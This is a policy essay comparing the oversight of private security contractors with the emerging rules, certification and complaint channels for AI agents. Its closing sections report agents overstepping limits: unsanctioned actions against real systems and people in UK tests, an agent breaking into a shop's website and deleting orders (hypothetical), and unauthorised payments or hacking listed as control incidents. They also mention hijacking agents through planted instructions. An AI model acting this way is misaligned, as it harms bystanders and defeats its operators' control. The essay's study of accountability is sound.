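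Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were due for this kind of audit. They chose half of the plants in each region at random for a new system, which came to 233 plants, with 240 left under the old rules, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. The new system had four parts:

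- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to a random 20% of the audited plants and measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how well their figures matched the agency's.

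Late in the second year, the same agencies also checked a random sample of plants under the old rules. At those plants, 29% of audits reported a reading below the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a narrow pass attracts less attention from the regulator than a very clean result.

Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly for the plants that had not hired them. This makes it unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors.

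The researchers also measured emissions at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits, and average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For the average plant, this is a modest drop compared with how much plants typically differ from one another. Most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly.

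Gujarat's regulator later adopted new guidelines requiring that auditors be randomly assigned and their work checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as one package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, though other evidence in the study suggests that the second-year pay rule helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Private security differs in at least two ways. A second inspector can measure a chimney's smoke two weeks later and expect a similar reading, but nobody can go back and observe last month's convoy. The plants' regulator could also fine them or shut them down, whereas ICoCA can only suspend or expel a member.

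For these reasons, paying security auditors from a common fund would probably improve their reports more than guards' conduct. But the conflict of interest is the same in both industries, and the remedy looks feasible. Member firms already pay dues to ICoCA, which could also collect the audit fees, assign the certification bodies, and send a second team to a few sites without notice. That team could still check training records, weapons stores and whether local people know how to complain.

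A firm still chooses and pays its own certification body. ICoCA now accepts 15 of these bodies, while UKAS had accredited three in 2018. The wider choice makes it easier to shop for a lenient auditor, and ICoCA tries to limit this by refusing many bodies that it does not consider rigorous enough.

Only five of the 15 auditors are accredited for the security standards. For the other ten, an accreditation body checks that they are competent and impartial in general, but does not check their work against a security standard. ICoCA therefore interviews their staff and tests their competence itself. Its members had discouraged it from judging auditors directly at the time of the website study. ICoCA still encourages the ten to get the stricter accreditation.

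ICoCA has a milder version of the same conflict. According to its 2024 accounts, about 39% of its revenue came from firms' dues and more than half from government contributions. It ran a deficit of CHF 265,540 that year, after a slightly larger one in 2023, so losing members would affect its finances. But no single firm pays enough to have as much influence over ICoCA as a client has over a small certification body.

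### Deadlines and recertification

The easiest weakness to fix was that most members had no certificate. Firms could at first belong to ICoCA provisionally without one, but had to get it by 30 September 2018. Before that date, the members voted to extend the deadline. Under ICoCA's *Transitional Membership Process* (2020), existing members had two years from 15 April 2018 to get certified, and new members had two years from the day they joined. A firm that missed its deadline would lose its membership until it was certified.

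The number of certified firms rose slowly at first, from 16 of 92 full members in 2018 to the 23 firms counted in ICoCA (2020). By then ICoCA had also launched its first annual self-assessment, in which member firms report on how they apply the Code. By October 2025 it had certified 85 of its 107 full members. Part of this rise may come from affiliate status, which has no deadline for certification and suits firms that don't want a certificate. In late 2023 ICoCA's staff called the gap between affiliates and transitional members narrow, the main difference being that transitional members must be working towards a certificate.

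Certified firms must renew every three years, which gives ICoCA a regular chance to catch firms whose standards have slipped, as some firms' had by 2018. In April 2026 the staff told the board that 17 companies in ten countries had gone through renewal. A board member asked how often problems came up, and the minutes record that "significant issues are rare" (ICoCA, 2026). The staff explained that these firms had already met the requirements once and that ICoCA monitored them continuously.

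This could well be true. A firm that has kept its certificate for three years has probably kept its files in order, and its customers may watch its guards closely, as embassies tend to. Firms that expected to fail may not have reapplied.

But a weak check would produce the same result. If two of the 17 firms had serious problems, and the check caught such problems nine times out of ten, ICoCA would almost certainly have found at least one. If the check caught them only one time in ten, the chance of missing both would be 81% (0.9 × 0.9). A report that problems are rare is informative only if the check usually finds the problems that exist, and nobody has tested whether ICoCA's does. In Gujarat, the old audits also showed most plants passing, and unannounced visits revealed how many of those passes were false.

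The check may be weak. ICoCA says it monitors members through their self-assessments, the media and complaints. The self-assessments come from the firms, as Blackwater's reports from Iraq did, and the other two sources depend on a journalist noticing a problem or a victim coming forward. ICoCA spent CHF 77,447 on all travel in 2024, when its members and affiliates worked in about a hundred countries and sea areas. It carried out its first field-based review that December, at a Tanzanian gold mine, eleven years after it opened.

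Its staff do visit members for other purposes. In March 2026 they went to Kenya to hold an award ceremony with SGA Security and spent three days documenting its good practice. Such a visit may well teach them about the company, but the company knows the date and purpose in advance.

On this evidence, the staff's answer shows at most that recertified firms usually have their documents in order. A stronger claim would need figures that ICoCA does not publish, such as how many faults the auditors found at each firm and how many certificates they suspended. It would also need some unannounced second visits to test the auditors. As a smaller step, repeating the website study on the firms now certified would cost very little and show whether people outside those firms can at least find out how to complain.

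## What happens to a complaint

If a guard from a certified firm beats a villager he caught inside a mine, the villager is meant to complain first through the firm's own grievance mechanism. ICoCA steps in mainly when that fails.

ICoCA and DCAF's *Collecting, Documenting & Reporting on Private Security* (2021), a guide for campaign groups, lists the usual ways to complain to a firm, such as a phone number, a feedback box or a community liaison officer. According to the guide, every member and affiliate has such a channel, though in 2018 two of the 16 certified firms had none that an outsider could reach. ICoCA (2020) also advises firms on keeping complaints confidential and telling people that the channel exists.

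Some oil and mining companies want complaints about their guards to come to them instead of the security firm, so a villager who finds out which firm employs a guard may then learn that a different company handles the complaint. The villager can also write to the body that certified the firm, which could withdraw the certificate, or to the national licensing authority if there is one.

### What ICoCA can and cannot order

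If the villager thinks the firm's channel is unfair or out of reach, he can turn to ICoCA. The French text of its rules, *Procédures relatives à la réception et au traitement des plaintes* (2020), sets out what he must send. He has to name the firm, describe what it did, where and when, and confirm that the account is true. He can replace his own name with a description such as "local landowner" if he has a representative whom ICoCA can contact. If something is missing, the staff send the complaint back with an explanation and he can try again.

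The staff then check whether the facts, if true, would breach the Code. Under ICoCA's articles of association, a complaint must also allege harm to a particular person, and pure contract or personnel disputes don't count. A beating passes these tests, but it is probably also a crime, so the staff must work out which police force or court is responsible and tell the villager. ICoCA can also report the crime after consulting him. The staff stop work on the complaint until the board decides whether to refer it. This procedure is sensible where the police are honest, but otherwise it sends the most serious complaints to an authority that the villager may fear.

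If a complaint stays with ICoCA, its staff review the firm's grievance mechanism. If they think it could settle the matter, they have 30 days to point the villager to it and to other options, such as the client's complaints office, mediation or the courts. If they think it is inadequate, the board can recommend improvements to the firm. Within 60 days it offers the villager either ICoCA's staff as go-betweens or an outside mediator whom both sides accept. The staff can help him use a procedure, but they must stay neutral and cannot advise or represent him.

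In this process, ICoCA examines whether the firm's complaints channel is good enough, and does not have to decide whether the guard beat the villager. If ICoCA's staff suspect a breach of the Code itself, they can pass the matter to its monitoring side, and the board can then demand a correction by a set date.

ICoCA cannot award damages, because its articles state that it "shall not impose a specific award on the parties". The firm pays the villager's hospital bill only if it chooses to, agrees to in mediation or is ordered to by a court. The board can also treat a complaint as dealt with once the villager has taken up one of the suggested procedures, even if the outcome is not yet known. If he takes up none of them, the staff close the file. A closed complaint is therefore weak evidence that anyone got a remedy.

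The penalties are suspension and termination of membership, and they apply to firms that fail to make the corrections the board asks for or don't cooperate in good faith. A firm whose guard beat someone can keep its membership if it makes the corrections and cooperates. There is a case for this, because an expelled firm goes on guarding its clients' sites without ICoCA monitoring it. But it means the harm itself carries no fixed penalty.

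### The published numbers

ICoCA counts complaints from 2015, although it entered what it called its operational phase only in September 2016, when its members adopted key procedures, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported. The figures have appeared in several places, updated at different times:

| | Figures to the end of 2024 | Annual report, 27 November 2025 | Latest figures for 2025 |
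|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints in the year | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Complaints since 2015 | 48 | not given | 57 |
| Of these, alleging a breach of the Code | 10 | not given | 19 |
| Active compliance concerns | not given | 7 | 13 |
| Terminations in the year | not given | 0 | 1 |

The totals in the last column don't add up. If 14 complaints came in during 2025, the total since 2015 should be 62, but ICoCA gives 57, which is 48 plus the nine it had counted by November. The number alleging a breach also rose by only nine, from 10 to 19, although all 14 of the 2025 complaints alleged one. Most likely, someone updated the figures for the year but not the running totals, so the true totals are probably 62 complaints, 24 of them alleging a breach.

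ICoCA's figures are also inconsistent about how many complaints concern members. In the latest figures, 23 of the 57 complaints are against member firms, including 10 in 2025, leaving the rest for affiliates and others. But an older ICoCA page, *Registering a Complaint*, labels its breakdown of all 48 earlier complaints "members only", probably by mistake.

By either count, ICoCA received about five complaints a year in its first decade, of which about one a year alleged a breach of the Code. Many of the others seem to have come from the firms' own guards, since ICoCA lists unpaid salaries and broken employment contracts among the usual subjects of complaints. It does not publish how many complainants were outsiders like the villager.

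In 2025 more people alleged breaches than in the previous ten years together. The number of firms grew by only about an eighth in the year to October 2025, which can't explain much of the increase. Guards may have behaved worse, or more people may have heard of ICoCA. ICoCA may also have changed what it counts. In November 2025 it reported nine further complaints that it had turned away because they were not about security companies. In earlier years it might have counted such cases among the complaints that alleged no breach.

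The 13 active compliance concerns are possible breaches that ICoCA has picked up from complaints or its own monitoring. Ten of them involve misconduct by staff, two involve management and one falls under "other".

By 2018, five years after it opened, ICoCA had not suspended any firm for breaching the Code. It terminated one firm's membership in 2025, apparently in the last weeks of the year. ICoCA lists two possible reasons for terminations, failing to hand in the yearly self-assessment and failing to cooperate in good faith, and it recorded zero for both. It gave no other reason and did not name the firm. The firm may have hurt someone, but a firm can also lose its membership for missing its certification deadline. ICoCA's figures leave out suspensions, so they don't show whether it has used that lesser penalty since 2018.

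### The review at North Mara

ICoCA can also look into a firm without receiving a complaint. It carried out its first field-based review at the North Mara gold mine in northern Tanzania, which has one of the worst records of violence of any mine in Africa.

Barrick, a Canadian mining company and an ICoCA observer, has controlled the mine since 2006. Villagers from the surrounding Kuria communities, many of whom have lost land to the mine, climb into its waste dumps to look for leftover gold. Tanzanian police guard the site under an agreement with the mine, which pays them allowances. By November 2022, RAID, a British group that investigates companies, had counted at least 77 people killed and 304 wounded in violence linked to the mine's security. Unarmed guards from SGA Tanzania, part of the certified firm SGA Security, also work at the mine.

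In April 2024, UN human rights experts wrote to Barrick about allegations of killings, torture and sexual abuse by security forces and private contractors. They cited 12 deaths. Barrick called the allegations "misdirected, unfounded", according to Engineering News' *Allegations of human rights abuses 'unfounded', Barrick Gold tells UNHRC*.

After the letter, ICoCA staff asked whether SGA was keeping to the Code, whether it should have taken the contract at all, and what the mine could learn from other sites. They interviewed campaign groups that knew the area, then visited the mine from 11 to 13 December 2024. They spoke to guards, managers, the regional police commander and community representatives. In its public summary, ICoCA (2024) reported no credible evidence that SGA had taken part in abuses, and noted that the UN letter was unclear about what SGA itself was supposed to have done.

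That finding is plausible. SGA's guards at the mine carry no weapons, not even batons, and are instructed to back away from confrontation. The mine's critics mostly blame the police too. *Reported Violence against Indigenous Kuria by Mine Police* (Coumans 2024), published in October 2024, two months before the review, describes 28 alleged cases from 2023 and 2024. Coumans, who works for the campaign group MiningWatch Canada, interviewed victims and the families of the dead. In her account, police shot, beat or tortured people, including bystanders on nearby roads, and seriously wounded two teenagers. She withheld the villagers' names to protect them, so outsiders can't easily check the cases. But Human Rights Watch's *Tanzania* (2024) also reports that police guarding the mine were linked to at least six killings between February and June of that year.

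ICoCA's staff could examine only private security. When intruders refuse to leave or turn threatening, SGA's guards call the police and hand the matter over. A guard can follow the Code in making that call, and the officer who responds may still shoot the intruder. The Code forbids a firm to take a contract knowing that the work would directly and materially conflict with human rights law. ICoCA concluded that SGA had not broken this rule, but that question seems hard to settle without investigating what the police did after the guards called them. RAID (2019) had already argued that private guards, a mine's own security staff and the police it pays must be examined together.

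Barrick denies that it controls the police. It also cites Tanzania's human rights commission, which it says found no human rights violations in relation to security at the mine. Coumans quotes a July 2024 statement in which the same commission recognised deaths and injuries in clashes between police and young people who enter the mine. Both accounts can be accurate if the commission accepted that people had died but did not think the police had violated their rights.

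The review was also closer to the companies than to the villagers. Barrick hosted it, and ICoCA's *Due Diligence for Responsible Security in Tanzania* (2025) thanks SGA for an invitation to its fortieth anniversary celebration on the same trip. The staff gave their detailed report and recommendations to SGA and Barrick. The two-page public summary, announced the following September, leaves out the recommendations, so outsiders can't check whether the companies acted on them.

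According to the summary, Barrick's community work has improved relations, and mine staff can now move freely in the town. Most of the villagers Coumans met that year saw little hope of improvement. ICoCA has agreed to make a follow-up visit, which would be more informative if its staff could also ask what happens after the guards call the police.

### Why an injured person may not complain

Villagers near North Mara told Coumans why they had not complained. A man who said that police had killed his brother explained: "I have not gone to complain because they won't listen or understand." Others said that wounded people get treatment in hiding because they fear arrest. By 2014 the mine's own grievance mechanism had reportedly compensated more than 60 people who complained of violence, as well as 14 victims of sexual assault. Villagers said in 2024 that it no longer responded to people whom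 the police had injured. ICoCA can't take up those cases, because it accepts complaints only about its members and affiliates.

Even when a member firm's guard is responsible, the victim has to know that to complain to the right body. ICoCA and DCAF point out that guards and police often work in mixed teams, and that officers take private security shifts in their free time. The uniform may be the victim's only clue to who someone was working for. An international firm may also have subcontracted the job to a local one that the victim has never heard of.

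Language is another obstacle. ICoCA's staff take complaints in English, French, Spanish, Italian and German, and may ask a member campaign group to help with others. Arabic is not one of the five, although ICoCA has many member firms in Iraq. If there is a campaign group nearby, it can also help someone who has no internet connection or is afraid to write.

At another Tanzanian mine, Williamson Diamonds, people did talk about guards. GardaWorld, an ICoCA firm, took over security there in March 2021. In a letter to the firm, the research group IPIS (2023) reported that most villagers found its guards less violent than the previous contractor's. But IPIS still heard frequent accounts of severe beatings, mostly with batons on the legs, arms or joints. ICoCA's statistics do not identify firms or countries, so it is impossible to tell whether any of those people complained to it.

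So a low number of complaints means very little by itself. Ten complaints alleging a breach in ten years could mean that guards committed ten abuses and every victim complained, or that they committed a thousand abuses and only 1% of victims complained.

Company reports do not settle the matter either. For 2024, when it had about 157 member firms, ICoCA lists two company-reported incidents involving the use of force. In Iraq alone, the Defense Department's contractors had 109 incidents of weapons fire in ten months of 2008 and 2009. Either ICoCA's figure covers only incidents that led to complaints, which is likely because it matches the number of such complaints, or firms are leaving most incidents out.

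A survey would be more useful than either count. Researchers could ask people living near guarded sites whether a guard had hurt them, whether they knew where to complain, and whether they had done so. If most knew how to complain and few had reason to, the low numbers would be reassuring. Until someone runs such a survey, a rise like the one in 2025 might be a good sign, if it means that more victims have learned where to complain.

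ICoCA seems to recognise the problem. In August 2025 it and several partner groups launched the Corporate Accountability Initiative, which the European Union helps fund. Over three years, they plan to train campaign groups in six countries, including Iraq, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo, to document abuses linked to private security and bring cases to court. The first regional workshop, in Lubumbashi, had 20 participants.

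### Ten staff and a shrinking reserve

ICoCA would struggle to investigate many complaints even if it received them. In 2024 it had no more than ten full-time staff to certify and monitor its firms and handle complaints about them. A visit to one mine in Tanzania took three days, a good part of the trip, in a year when ICoCA cut travel spending by more than 40%.

According to its accounts, ICoCA's reserve fell from CHF 789,875 at the end of 2022 to CHF 236,313 two years later, enough for about six weeks of spending. It also borrowed CHF 313,998 to fit out new offices in Geneva. American government contributions fell from CHF 352,653 in 2022 to CHF 108,167 in 2024. The United States is not on the list of government funders for 2025, though an American official still sat on the board.

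Switzerland and Britain have kept contributing, and the EU has become a funder. But the EU grant is for the Corporate Accountability Initiative, and Britain's 2024 money was also tied to particular purposes. The money for an unplanned field review has to come from dues and the Swiss contribution, which mostly pay for salaries.

### What courts have done

Unlike ICoCA, courts can decide what happened, punish a guard and order a company to pay, but they seldom get that far. In 2022 the UN's mercenaries working group devoted a report to victims' lack of access to justice and remedies (summarised in UN Geneva, 2022). ICoCA writes that prosecutors have won very few cases over corporate complicity in abuses by private security.

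The Nisour Square prosecution is the best-known success, and it nearly failed. American prosecutors charged five Blackwater guards in December 2008. A year later a judge dismissed the case because prosecutors had relied on statements the guards gave State Department investigators under threat of losing their jobs. An appeals court revived it in 2011. About thirty Iraqis travelled to Washington to testify, and in 2014 a jury convicted one guard of murder and three of manslaughter. In 2017 an appeals court overturned the murder conviction and the other three men's 30-year sentences. A new jury convicted the first guard of murder again, and a judge gave the others between 12 and 15 years. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

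The dismissal matters for any system that makes guards report what they do. A buyer that requires a statement after every shooting learns more about its contractors, but if guards must talk or be fired, prosecutors may be unable to use what they say. Investigators have to keep the criminal inquiry separate from the buyer's inquiry from the start.

The largest award against a contractor came from a civil case. CACI, an American company, supplied interrogators to the US Army at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. Three Iraqis who had been held there sued the company in 2008, arguing that its staff had conspired with soldiers to abuse them. CACI tried repeatedly to have the case thrown out. At trial, its main defence was that the Army controlled the interrogators. The first jury could not agree, but in November 2024 a second jury awarded the men $42 million, or $14 million each. A federal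 appeals court heard CACI's appeal in September 2025. American courts martial had convicted soldiers over the abuse, but no CACI employee faced criminal charges.

Villagers from North Mara have also gone to court abroad. Barrick's subsidiaries settled two British cases, with 13 claimants in 2015 and 14 in 2024. A Canadian case has gone worse for the claimants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *21 Indigenous Kurya community members file lawsuit in Canada against Barrick Gold*. The 21 villagers, later joined by 11 more, sued Barrick in Ontario in 2022, alleging killings, shootings and torture by the police. In November 2024 the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the allegations were true, because it thought Tanzania was the proper place to hear them. The Ontario Court of Appeal agreed on 7 April 2026, and the villagers plan to appeal to the Supreme Court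 of Canada. If they lose there, they will have to sue in Tanzania, whose police they accuse and whose government owns 16% of the mine.

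## The voluntary rules AI agents have now

Private security firms have one code and one association to oversee it. AI agents have a scatter of rules from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, standards bodies and AI companies, and nobody combines a code, certification, monitoring and complaints as ICoCA does. Some of the rules are for developers, who train the models. Others are for deployers, who put agents built on those models to work. The main ones in December 2026 were:

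| Rules | Issuer and date | Who has taken them on | Legal backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission, July 2025 | 21 listed companies, plus xAI for one chapter | The EU accepts it as proof of compliance with its AI Act |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | British and South Korean governments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, 20 later | None |
| Key practices for agent incidents | Three US agencies, October 2026 | Nobody signs | None |
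| Framework for agentic AI | Singapore's IMDA, January 2026 | Nobody signs | None |
| Draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct | Microsoft, September 2026 | Microsoft, for its own models | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Two international standards bodies, December 2023 | Companies that pay for an audit | None of its own |
| AIUC-1 | A private American company, 2025 | Companies that pay for an audit | None |

### The European code and the law behind it

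The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which most agents run on. The Code of Practice (the EU code) explains in detail how to meet those duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all these developers. The chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks. It is the most relevant chapter to agents because those risks include loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

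A company signs by emailing a form to the Commission, which is about as easy as sending the letter that security firms once sent the Swiss government. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, has legal powers over the signatory. For companies that sign, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the code. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, though models already on the market have until 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

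Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. So the list has not grown and may have shrunk. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on it.

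Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation, but it is still legally required to comply with the AI Act. By contrast, a security firm that never signed the Code had no obligations to ICoCA. Meta did sign a later EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission.

The EU code covers agents only in part, because it is for model developers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU wrote the AI Act before agents were in wide use. Its drafters assumed that an AI system stays much the same after release and that each company's responsibility for it is clear. But the company that develops an agent's model, the company that builds the agent and the company that deploys it may each know only part of what the agent does.

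Gardhouse and colleagues' main example is a vending machine that Anthropic's model Claude ran as an agent. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The agent failed at its job, but this was nothing like the large-scale harm the safety chapter is meant to prevent. Much of the damage agents do is likely to be of this smaller kind.

### Codes without a law

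In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at an AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would judge severe risks from their most advanced models. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below thresholds they set themselves. The governments at the summit created no body to check compliance. METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Outsiders can easily verify that a company has published a framework, but the company can make its promise about risk easier to keep by setting its thresholds high.

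American agencies have written more specifically about agents. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Much of this work is unfinished. For example, NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December on a draft list of the ways attackers can exploit agents.

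The most developed text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency). "Super intelligence" is the American government's new term for AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach limits its operator set. Examples include making unauthorised payments, contacting outsiders without permission and breaking into computers. If an attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the case is not primarily a control incident, even though the harm to a person whose data the agent deletes is the same.

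Several of the ten practices resemble the security firms' Code. Under these practices, organisations should give each agent clear rules and only the access its task requires. After an incident, they should preserve the evidence, stop the agent, coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. They should prepare criteria for scoring near misses and work with outside auditors.

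One of the ten practices advises organisations to create a channel through which affected outsiders can report incidents. This is the closest equivalent to the grievance mechanism that security firms must have, but it is a single sentence, while their Code requires a fair procedure and an effective remedy. All ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, and add only that they "may also apply to deployers".

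Other guidance focuses more on deployers. In April 2026 the NSA and cybersecurity agencies from Australia and other countries published a guide to adopting agents carefully (NSA, 2026). Singapore had already launched a framework for deployers on 22 January (MDDI, 2026). Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks and to make particular people accountable for what it does. IMDA updated the framework in May after hearing from industry (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The new version covers systems of several agents, agents bought from other companies, and staff trusting automated output too readily.

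Companies can legally ignore Singapore's framework, but the government may not accept that for long. By October it was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

Companies also write codes for their own models. THE Journal, a magazine on technology in education, reported in September 2026 that Microsoft had published a draft ranking human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide its work from 2027. The draft is closer to the instructions a security firm gives its guards than to the Code the firm signs. Both the draft and those instructions will matter only if training makes the models or guards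 follow them.

### Certificates and the people who issue them

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard that requires a company to have policies for its AI work, assess the risks and put people in charge of them. Companies pay certification bodies to audit them against it, as private security firms do with their own standards. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had a certificate. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI of any kind, so a company running a spam filter could hold the same certificate as one running agents with access to bank accounts.

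AIUC-1 is a standard specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, published it in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data protection and effects on society. It calls for an audit of the company's controls and technical tests of the agent. PSC.1 has no equivalent tests for guards, though it is unclear how much such tests can prove. Insurers have some reason to want honest results, since they pay when an agent does damage. But the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also has a commercial interest in spreading its own standard.

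In October 2026 Singapore's IMDA announced a programme to accredit third-party AI testing firms, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. UKAS similarly accredits the auditors of security firms. IMDA also published a starter kit for organisations that want to test agents, which begins with identifying risks and designing tests. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it reaches and the decisions it makes, and that the government launched it after reports of agents acting in unintended ways.

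Official approval may help buyers as much as testers. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related matters, and they found that companies were unsure which rules to follow and which firms to hire to check their compliance. Private security firms had two standards to choose from, and the weaker auditors were still hard to spot.

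### Whether companies keep their promises

Before the Seoul summit, fifteen AI companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House, seven in July 2023 and eight that September. Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the best-known scoring of such promises, rates all sixteen companies on eight commitments, using their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

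The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, took the top six places. Each scored at least 66%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The Forum publishes technical reports to help its members keep such commitments, so membership may have improved their scores. But the gap could also be a selection effect, like the one that complicates any comparison of ICoCA's members with other firms. The researchers suspect that the companies that signed first already worked in ways that suited the commitments. Extra time is a weaker explanation, because the July and September signatories had all had more than 15 months when they were scored.

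These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company would score highly if it published a good policy and then ignored it, and zero if it protected its models well but disclosed nothing about it. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt's check of sixteen security firms' websites had the same limit.

The AI Agent Index applies a similar method to agents already in use. The latest edition, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents and draws on public information and correspondence with their developers. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information on third-party testing for 23. The first edition, a year earlier, covered 67 agents. Developers had published a safety policy for 13 of them and reported an outside safety evaluation for fewer than one in ten. The two samples differ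 too much to show a trend, but both editions found that developers described what their agents could do much more readily than how they had tested them for safety.

Some developers may test thoroughly but publish little, for fear of helping attackers or competitors. Without published results, a deployer choosing between two agents can't tell which developer did the testing.

Governments could find out more than the public can, but few have given themselves the power to do so. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that are not home to a leading developer. As of 30 July 2026, only 22% of the provisions covered were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost no public body that evaluated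 models had the power to act on its findings. Most binding duties fell on deployers, buyers and online platforms rather than on the companies that build the models.

Public testing can still reveal facts that would otherwise stay hidden. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people on nineteen occasions across ten test runs. Two leading developers published similar accounts of their own tests. ICoCA, the association that oversees the code of conduct for private security firms, has published nothing as detailed about its members' guards.

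### Who can complain about an agent

Suppose an agent breaks into a small shop's website while working on a task for its user and deletes a week of orders. The owner first has to find out whose agent it was, without even a uniform to go by, as there would be with a guard. NIST is working on this problem, and Booth (2026) sets out principles for systems that would identify agents in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Identifying the agent would not by itself settle who has to answer for the damage. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that today's protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent.

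If the owner traces the agent and lives in the EU, they can complain to the AI Office. Any person or company with grounds to think that someone has broken the AI Act can use its complaint form, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Complaints cannot be anonymous, but they can be in any official EU language, whereas ICoCA offers five languages. The AI Office mainly supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and national authorities deal with most of the rest.

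The owner cannot use the form to complain that the developer broke the EU code. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the duties that the EU code explains. Companies that build products on a developer's model can complain about those articles through a separate Commission channel. People who work with a developer can report violations anonymously through the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A bystander whom the agent harmed can use neither channel. ICoCA's process is weaker in most ways, but it lets an injured outsider allege a breach of the Code.

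That leaves the owner with few grounds for a complaint. The Act's bans on manipulative and other especially harmful systems are in force, and so are its rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI. An agent that deletes a shop's orders probably breaks neither. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that many agents will not count as high-risk. If a complaint did succeed, it would lead to enforcement against the company, and the owner would still have to seek damages in court.

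California requires developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Members of the public can report them too. These incidents are mostly events that kill or injure people or signal a catastrophic risk. Schwab and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with the EU's rules that found gaps in this law. Developers don't have to report near misses, and the law has no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. If one agent wiped the records of ten thousand shops, its developer might not have to report any of the losses.

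The owner could also submit the case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. Schwab and colleagues report that it recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. This is as hard to interpret as the rise in ICoCA's complaints. The database can publicize a problem but can't require anyone to fix it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which presents findings from a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, lists work still to do, including sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

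Large developers take reports of misuse and security flaws through web forms and email addresses, which mainly serve their own users and security researchers. In October 2026 American agencies were still advising organisations to open a channel for affected outsiders, which suggests that such channels are not yet standard. A deployer may be easier to reach, since it often has customer service, but the shop owner is not its customer.

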